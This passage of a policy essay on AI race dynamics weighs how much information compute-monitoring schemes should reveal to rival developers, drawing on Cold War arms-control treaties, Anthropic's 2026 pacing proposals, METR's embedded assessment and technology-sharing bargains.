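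Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang apply similar reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect a state that sees a rival approaching dominance in AI to sabotage the project, perhaps by secretly interfering with training or launching a cyberattack, and in the extreme case by bombing data centres. They call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction" and think the threat of sabotage could deter states from trying to dominate. They also favour some transparency about data centres, so that rivals do not attack harmless ones.

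Deterrence of this kind needs monitoring, because a state can't threaten a project it doesn't know about. But the threat also gives each state a reason to hide its data centres. The watching state in Bas and Coe's model knows what the second stage looks like. A government that relied on counts of computing operations would not know this, so it might attack an ordinary project or miss a dangerous one. With more accurate evidence it would make fewer mistakes, but it would also know exactly when to strike.

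### Agreements that monitoring made possible

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from the agreements of the later Cold War. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers, to be verified by inspections. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections, and American officials privately disliked them too. By 1972 each side could count the other's missile silos from space, and they signed SALT I, the first agreement to limit long-range missiles. It did this by limiting launchers, which satellites could see, rather than the missiles themselves. Each country also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

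SALT I left the Soviet Union with 1,618 ICBM launchers and the United States with 1,054. Everyone knew the Soviet Union was ahead by this measure, but the United States did not rush to build more launchers. Instead, it put several warheads, which satellites could not count, on each missile. SALT I slowed the competition where each side could watch the other, but the competition continued elsewhere, much as the naval treaties had left navies free to build smaller ships.

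Satellites could not reliably track the smaller missiles that trucks carried around Europe. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials then realised they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own factories either. According to Coe and Vaynman, the solution was to limit what inspectors could see. American inspectors would watch the gate of one Soviet missile factory, using a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one made in the same place.

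The Soviet leadership had decided that its generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence, and that inspections would embarrass the army without weakening it. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, and they went on to destroy almost 2,700 missiles.

The START treaties added regular exchanges of data. Under New START, in force from 2011, the United States and Russia told each other twice a year how many warheads and launchers they had deployed, and each could make up to 18 inspections a year. This information covered both position and conduct, and neither side responded with a sudden build-up. The two arsenals had by then fallen far below their Cold War peak. The end of the Cold War caused much of that fall, but inspections let each government reduce its forces without taking the other's word.

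The system broke down in stages. New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency process (American Academy of Arts and Sciences, *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control and the Impact of the Russia-Ukraine War*). The INF Treaty and the Open Skies Treaty, which had allowed observation flights, had already collapsed. New START expired on 5 February 2026. Rakotoarimanga (2026), in *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*, calls it the last binding transparency framework for American and Russian strategic forces.

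Satellite images can still show how many silos and submarines Russia and the United States have, but not whether either country has moved warheads from storage onto existing missiles, which inspectors used to check. Each government must now guess how many warheads the other has deployed, and the missile gap is a reason to fear that it will guess too high. Ten months is too short to tell whether that is happening. Relations also broke down before transparency did, which suggests some caution about cause and effect. Monitoring helped rivals reach an agreement when they wanted one, but it could not stop them from abandoning it.

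### Where the comparison with AI fails

Missiles can be counted, and ten times as many can destroy roughly ten times as many targets, whereas the number of computing operations is a poor guide to an AI system's capability. A missile force also takes years to build, so exchanging figures twice a year was frequent enough, but an AI developer can gain or lose a lead within six months.

A country can also be far behind in nuclear weapons and still be safe. China kept a few hundred warheads for decades while the two largest powers had thousands, because even a few surviving missiles could destroy an enemy's cities. Once the Soviet Union had enough missiles to retaliate after an attack, it could let the United States know its numbers without inviting one. Nobody has shown that a smaller training run protects its owner in this way. A competitor that is behind in AI and fears a rival's breakthrough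 may feel more like Khrushchev in 1961, with little to protect it once others know how far behind it is.

Nuclear weapons also pose a different kind of danger. They threaten the world mainly if someone uses them, whereas the race models concern a technology that could cause a disaster because its builders hurried. Most of the Cold War evidence is about how many weapons governments built after learning about a rival's capabilities, and little of it covers the precautions they dropped. The R-16 explosion is the closest equivalent to a disaster caused by haste, but it killed only people near the launch pad. If a rushed AI system could harm everyone, its developers might be more careful than the R-16's engineers were, but the damage from a mistake would be far greater.

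## Whether limits on who sees the data can keep the benefit and avoid the harm

Ideally, AI monitoring would work like the sensor at the Soviet missile factory, confirming that a developer had kept to a limit without showing its rivals how far ahead or behind it was. How close a scheme can get to that depends on who receives the data, how detailed they are, how soon they arrive, and whether the developers have agreed on a limit.

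Suppose two developers have each promised to use no more than 100 units of compute on their next model. One has used 60 units and the other 90. Before any monitoring, each thinks its rival is equally likely to have used any amount from 0 to 200 units.

### How much detail to publish

The table shows what each developer could work out from different reports.

| What the monitor publishes | Rival's figure, as seen from 60 | Rival's figure, as seen from 90 | Chance of being ahead, as seen from 60 | Chance of being ahead, as seen from 90 |
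|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 to 200 | 0 to 200 | 30% | 45% |
| A certificate that both are under 100 | 0 to 100 | 0 to 100 | 60% | 90% |
| Bands of 50 units | 50 to 100 | 50 to 100 | 20% | 80% |
| Bands of 25 units | 75 to 100 | 50 to 75 | 0% | 100% |
| Exact figures | 90 | 60 | 0% | 100% |

Bands reveal more to a rival than to the public, because a rival also knows its own figure. Suppose one developer is at 60 units and the other is somewhere between 75 and 100. If the bands are 50 units wide, both developers fall in the band from 50 to 100, and a newspaper reader might think they were level. The developer at 60 would see that most of the band lay above it and conclude that it was probably behind. If the bands are 25 units wide, both developers would know who was ahead, and exact figures would add only the size of the gap. Narrow bands can also mislead the public, since developers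 at 74 and 76 would fall into different bands and could look almost 50 units apart.

A yes-or-no certificate reveals much less about each developer's position than exact figures would, but it still removes most of the fear. Without monitoring, a developer at 60 that plans for the worst has to allow for a rival 140 units ahead. The certificate reduces that worst-case lead to 40 units, and exact figures would reduce it only a little further, to 30. However, the certificate leaves both developers thinking they are probably ahead when one of them is behind.

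Armstrong and colleagues' model gives a rough idea of how this affects safety. Suppose compute measures capability perfectly and 100 units of compute equal 1 point of capability in the model. Exact figures then correspond to the model's public-information case, where the leader sets its safety at the capability gap divided by enmity, or 0.3/enmity. With a certificate, the developers' information stays private, and the leader's safety is 0.9/(1 + enmity).

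| Enmity | Disaster risk with exact figures | Disaster risk with a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 31% |

The certificate is safer than exact figures when the teams are bitter rivals, but exact figures are safer when the teams are less hostile, because the leader can see that it has time for its tests. In this model, the certificate is no more dangerous than publishing nothing, since under private information a team's safety depends only on its own capability and on the enmity between teams.

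Without an agreed cap, there would be no promise for a certificate to confirm, and a count of operations would reveal only a developer's position. A cap can also reveal position. If everyone expects both developers to use their full 100 units, each knows in advance the total the other will use. They would then compete through better methods, which the cap does not cover, much as SALT I left the superpowers free to add warheads to their missiles.

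### What the proposals of 2026 would reveal

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive proposed pacing, or deliberately slowing, frontier AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that training would continue, but the plan would ensure that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm it. Each company would first give embedded evaluators the kind of access an employee has. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei calls embedding evaluators the key step for making any promise verifiable, and Anthropic committed only to that step.

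By November the company had begun working with such evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building its own successors), and pacing.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out three things to track: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates its compute. For the week of 13 to 20 July, Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute and AI-driven research about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Anthropic expects the numbers to shift if companies coordinate on pacing. (It later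 released its pretraining loss curve for the same purpose, as Kaplan explains.)

Rivals can learn something about Anthropic's conduct from these percentages but very little about its position, because 6% could be a share of a small total or a huge one. But the figures came out on 17 September, about two months after the week they describe. Anthropic has since promised to delay its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. If confirmation took two months, rivals might not learn that the company had kept its promise until the delay was over.

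A regulator could therefore issue certificates of conduct at once and hold back exact figures on position until they are out of date. In most of Fudenberg and Koh's cases, news that a rival has stopped is more useful the sooner it arrives. Exact figures, however, become less provocative as they age. If the regulator published the 60 and the 90 a year late, rivals would learn who had been ahead, but either developer might have reached 100 since.

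*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes much more frequent reports, perhaps every two weeks. Each company would log every job on its chips, with details such as who started it and how many chip-hours it used. AI classifiers and people would then sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't. Work that improves both safety and capabilities would count as capabilities work. The company would publish the share of work in each category, and an independent auditor would verify the figures.

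One of their examples shows a company that isn't pacing, and the other a company that has moved compute away from capabilities work.

| Use of compute | No pacing | Pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities work | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

(The first row includes customer use that the company later trains on, which is 2% of all compute without pacing and about 1% with it.)

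Each report would also explain how the company made the estimate, give an error rate, and list discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would describe perhaps 30 projects the company had classed as not improving capabilities, chosen at random with probability proportional to the compute they used. Readers could then judge whether a supposed safety project looked like capabilities work. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the reports where misreporting has consequences, first in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires and later in financial disclosures or under a dedicated law.

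Larsen and Dean (2026), in the version on their blog, roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities work from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year. They think a year is probably too little to prevent AI from taking over, and would use it to put a more durable policy in place. They are not very confident in any particular detail.

A cap on the share of compute spent on capabilities would preserve the larger developer's advantage. Suppose the two developers have 400 and 600 units of compute, and each spends 15% on capabilities. They would report the same share, but one would be spending 60 units and the other 90. The larger developer would therefore find this cap easier to accept than its rival would. A cap on total units, such as 100 each, would let the smaller developer catch up.

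### What leaks anyway

Anyone who can estimate developers' total compute can use published shares to work out where each developer stands relative to the others. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) provides such estimates for five leading developers. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), these estimates cover the compute each developer uses for research and for running its models, whether it owns or rents the chips.

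Suppose outsiders can estimate the totals of 400 and 600 units to within a quarter. The developer using 60 units for capabilities would place its rival's total between 450 and 750. Once the rival published its 15% share, the developer would know that the rival was using between about 68 and 113 units for capabilities, and so was ahead. The developer using 90 units would work out that its rival was using between 45 and 75. The shares and outside estimates together would reveal who was ahead, as bands of 25 units would. Without the shares, neither developer could tell whether the other was using a fifth of its compute for capabilities or two-thirds.

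Financial figures can also reveal scale. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A rival can't calculate Anthropic's spending on safety by multiplying the $10 billion by Anthropic's 6%, because the 6% is a share of research compute only and the $10 billion also pays for serving customers. With a full breakdown like Dean and Larsen's, a rival could calculate it.

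Developers' own promises can also reveal whether they are ahead. If a company says it will slow down only while it is in the lead, rivals can infer from a report that it has cut capabilities work that it thinks it is winning. An unconditional cap avoids this because companies would obey it whether or not they were ahead.

### Who receives the figures

If the two developers exchanged their figures privately, each would learn everything that might make it hurry, and the public would learn nothing. Such exchanges may also be hard to arrange. Amodei warns that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and will need government support.

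A regulator could instead collect both figures and publish only that each was below 100. An independent inspector could reveal even less by reading the records at the company and taking away only whether each figure was below 100. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, considers an auditor's check the essential part of a scheme like Dean and Larsen's, and writes that publishing the results would be ideal but "isn't as necessary". The auditor would have to confirm that the jobs it could see matched the company's account and that the company had no other compute. Lifland thinks almost any limit on AI development would need both checks, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

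The strongest recent test of limited access took place at Anthropic, where METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use.

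METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025, although 1.3 or 3 times that rate would not have surprised it. Benchmark scores alone had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9.

Readers can check only part of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could reveal that Anthropic had redacted material, and whether its findings depended significantly on what was missing.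 The material METR saw but could not describe includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

Limited access corrected the public record in one respect. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version that METR read, which put the central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR could not have made that comparison without access to confidential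 material.

The redactions seem to have mainly covered how Anthropic was going faster, details that could help competitors copy it. But METR still published how much faster, which was the information most likely to alarm a rival. Using only the public version, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, though the company had said only that it might soon do so. A competitor could read the same pages and decide to hurry. The case is therefore good evidence that an inspector can protect technical secrets, but weak evidence that it can keep a company's position hidden from rivals.

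METR also could not check the figure most relevant to compute monitoring. Bot Mutiny reports that, halfway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned review of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about the split. The assessment therefore does not confirm the 6% that Anthropic published in September.

### Objections to keeping the data confidential

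A regulator that holds exact figures may leak them, and its staff may later work for a company they oversaw. In the summer of 2026 Matt Clifford, who chaired the British research funder ARIA, accepted a senior role at Anthropic. The House of Commons science committee (2026) asked ministers what would prevent the sharing, "intentional or otherwise", of commercially valuable information he had learned at ARIA. McDonald (2026), the science minister, replied that Clifford had to withdraw from decisions that could favour Anthropic, and that officials had agreed on safeguards for what he knew. Clifford resigned as chair on 6 September and agreed to stay for a transition period of up to two months. The letters contain no evidence that he passed anything on, but the safeguards depend largely on people not using what they remember.

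If the regulator in the example leaked the data to just one developer, that developer would know the gap and its rival would not. Armstrong and colleagues' model doesn't cover one-sided knowledge, so its percentages don't show whether such a leak would be worse than publishing the data to everyone. If inspectors never take the exact figures away, the regulator can't leak them.

Restricting the data to an inspector works only if people trust the inspector. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, has close social ties to Anthropic, and depends on access that the company can withdraw. METR acknowledges some of this. One member of its team received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access. It criticised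 them anyway, which counts in its favour, but a law guaranteeing its access would put it in a stronger position.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects more broadly to letting the industry police itself, and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed to slow it. A leader has an interest in rules that preserve its lead, as the 15% cap would for whichever company had the most compute.

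Trust is harder to establish between governments. China would have little reason to believe an American auditor's certificate. Inspectors from a neutral body might see other secrets, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman describe. The less detail an inspector releases, the more a rival has to rely on the inspector's honesty. If the developer at 60 published that figure, outsiders could at least check it against the developer's chip purchases and electricity use. They could check much less if they had only a certificate saying that the figure was below 100.

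Secrecy can also encourage rumours. A rival that sees a heavily redacted report may assume that the missing parts are alarming, as American officials assumed the worst about Soviet missiles after Sputnik. A certificate that compute use is below a stated limit reduces that fear more than a redacted report does, because anyone who believes the certificate can rule out a higher figure. It doesn't address fears that the other side has much better methods.

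The public loses the most when data go only to a regulator or inspector. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full METR report in November. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day that confidentiality might justify not publishing the material, but did not prevent Anthropic from showing it privately to a committee of Parliament. He asked for it in confidence by 11 December. Sharing the report this way would let elected politicians check METR's reasoning, although each extra reader makes a leak more likely.

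### The case for publishing everything

Full publication avoids most of these difficulties. Nobody has to trust an inspector, officials have no secret to leak, and researchers and journalists can look for mistakes. Competitors would be especially motivated to look for and report suspicious rises in each other's compute. They can already buy satellite pictures and hire analysts, so secrecy probably hides more from the public than from them.

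Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, asks companies to begin by publishing how much compute they used to train each model. The companies already know these figures, so they could publish them immediately. Altman and Amodei have both promised, in general terms, to be more open. Accurate figures would also prevent mistakes like Nesov's overestimate of Anthropic's training compute.

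This proposal carries little risk of intensifying a race when it covers models already on sale. Rivals can test those models themselves, so they would learn more from the operation count about how a company achieved that performance than about who is ahead. Running totals for an unreleased model are much more sensitive. In the example, publishing the 60 and the 90 during training would give the developer at 60 time to change its plans, but publishing them after both models were on sale would not. Figures for finished models do little to show whether a company is keeping a promise now, so they could supplement certificates but not replace them.

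The effect of publishing the share of compute each company spends on capabilities work is harder to assess. Everyone could see which companies were slowing down, and Larsen and Dean hope this would encourage a "race to the top". Everyone could also see which companies weren't, and people in the laboratory race experiment tended to copy a rival's unsafe choices. The outcome may depend on whether enough companies are slowing down at the start. The public would also need an agreed definition of capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield note that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does, which would be easy to enforce but would give the company no credit for moving compute to safety.

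### Sharing technology in return for restraint

A different kind of agreement relies less on precise monitoring because it gives each side a reason to keep its promise. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022, preliminary draft) models two states racing to build a transformative AI system. The first to build it gains a lot, and the other ends up worse off. Both can also benefit from smaller advances along the way, some of which turn out to harm everyone. Under the agreement, the state that is behind gives up the dangerous line of research, and the leader shares some of its other discoveries.

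Both sides save money because they no longer duplicate each other's discoveries. The laggard receives technology that the leader has already tested, so it avoids repeating the leader's mistakes. The leader faces less competition and can take more time before it deploys something risky.

If the leader paid the laggard over time to stop racing, it would have no reason to keep paying once it was so far ahead that the laggard could no longer threaten to race. The laggard would foresee this and refuse. A single large payment would also fail, because the laggard could take the money and race anyway. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader breaks the deal, so the leader has a continuing reason to honour it.

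The same threat is why the bargain can survive imperfect monitoring. Each side only has to expect that cheating would cost it more than it gained. As a simple illustration, suppose future shared technology is worth 20 to the laggard, compared with racing, and it could gain 4 by secretly doing the forbidden research. If discovery would end the deal, the laggard does better to keep its promise whenever the chance of discovery is at least

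4/20 = 20%.

The laggard may not be able to see whether the leader is sharing everything it promised. Stafford and Trager note that the leader can probably hide a discovery only by keeping it out of commercial products, and would then lose the profits. That loss is less of a deterrent if the hidden discovery brings the leader closer to winning the whole race. Still, they find that the bargain can work when either side sees the other imperfectly.

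The size of the gap between the leader and the laggard also matters. When the smaller advances bring little benefit, a laggard may stay out of the race because it is far enough behind. When the benefits are larger and winning matters a great deal, the bargain sometimes works only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. A laggard that is too far behind poses no real threat, so the leader has no reason to share anything. If the gap is too small, the laggard has a good chance of winning, and the leader has few discoveries to offer that would compensate the laggard for giving up that chance.

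If certificates showed two governments only that both were below 100 units, the governments could not tell whether the gap between them made a bargain possible. They would need some information about their positions to negotiate at all. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date, which would reveal its position on that date but not its current one.

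Stafford and Trager's example of the bargain is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have, though alliances also discouraged some of the others. Critics think the civilian help spread knowledge useful for weapons. This problem would probably be worse in AI, where a discovery that improves an ordinary product may also speed up the forbidden research. Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety but keep the controls on chip exports. He would therefore be asking the laggard for restraint without offering the technology that makes restraint worthwhile in Stafford and Trager's model.
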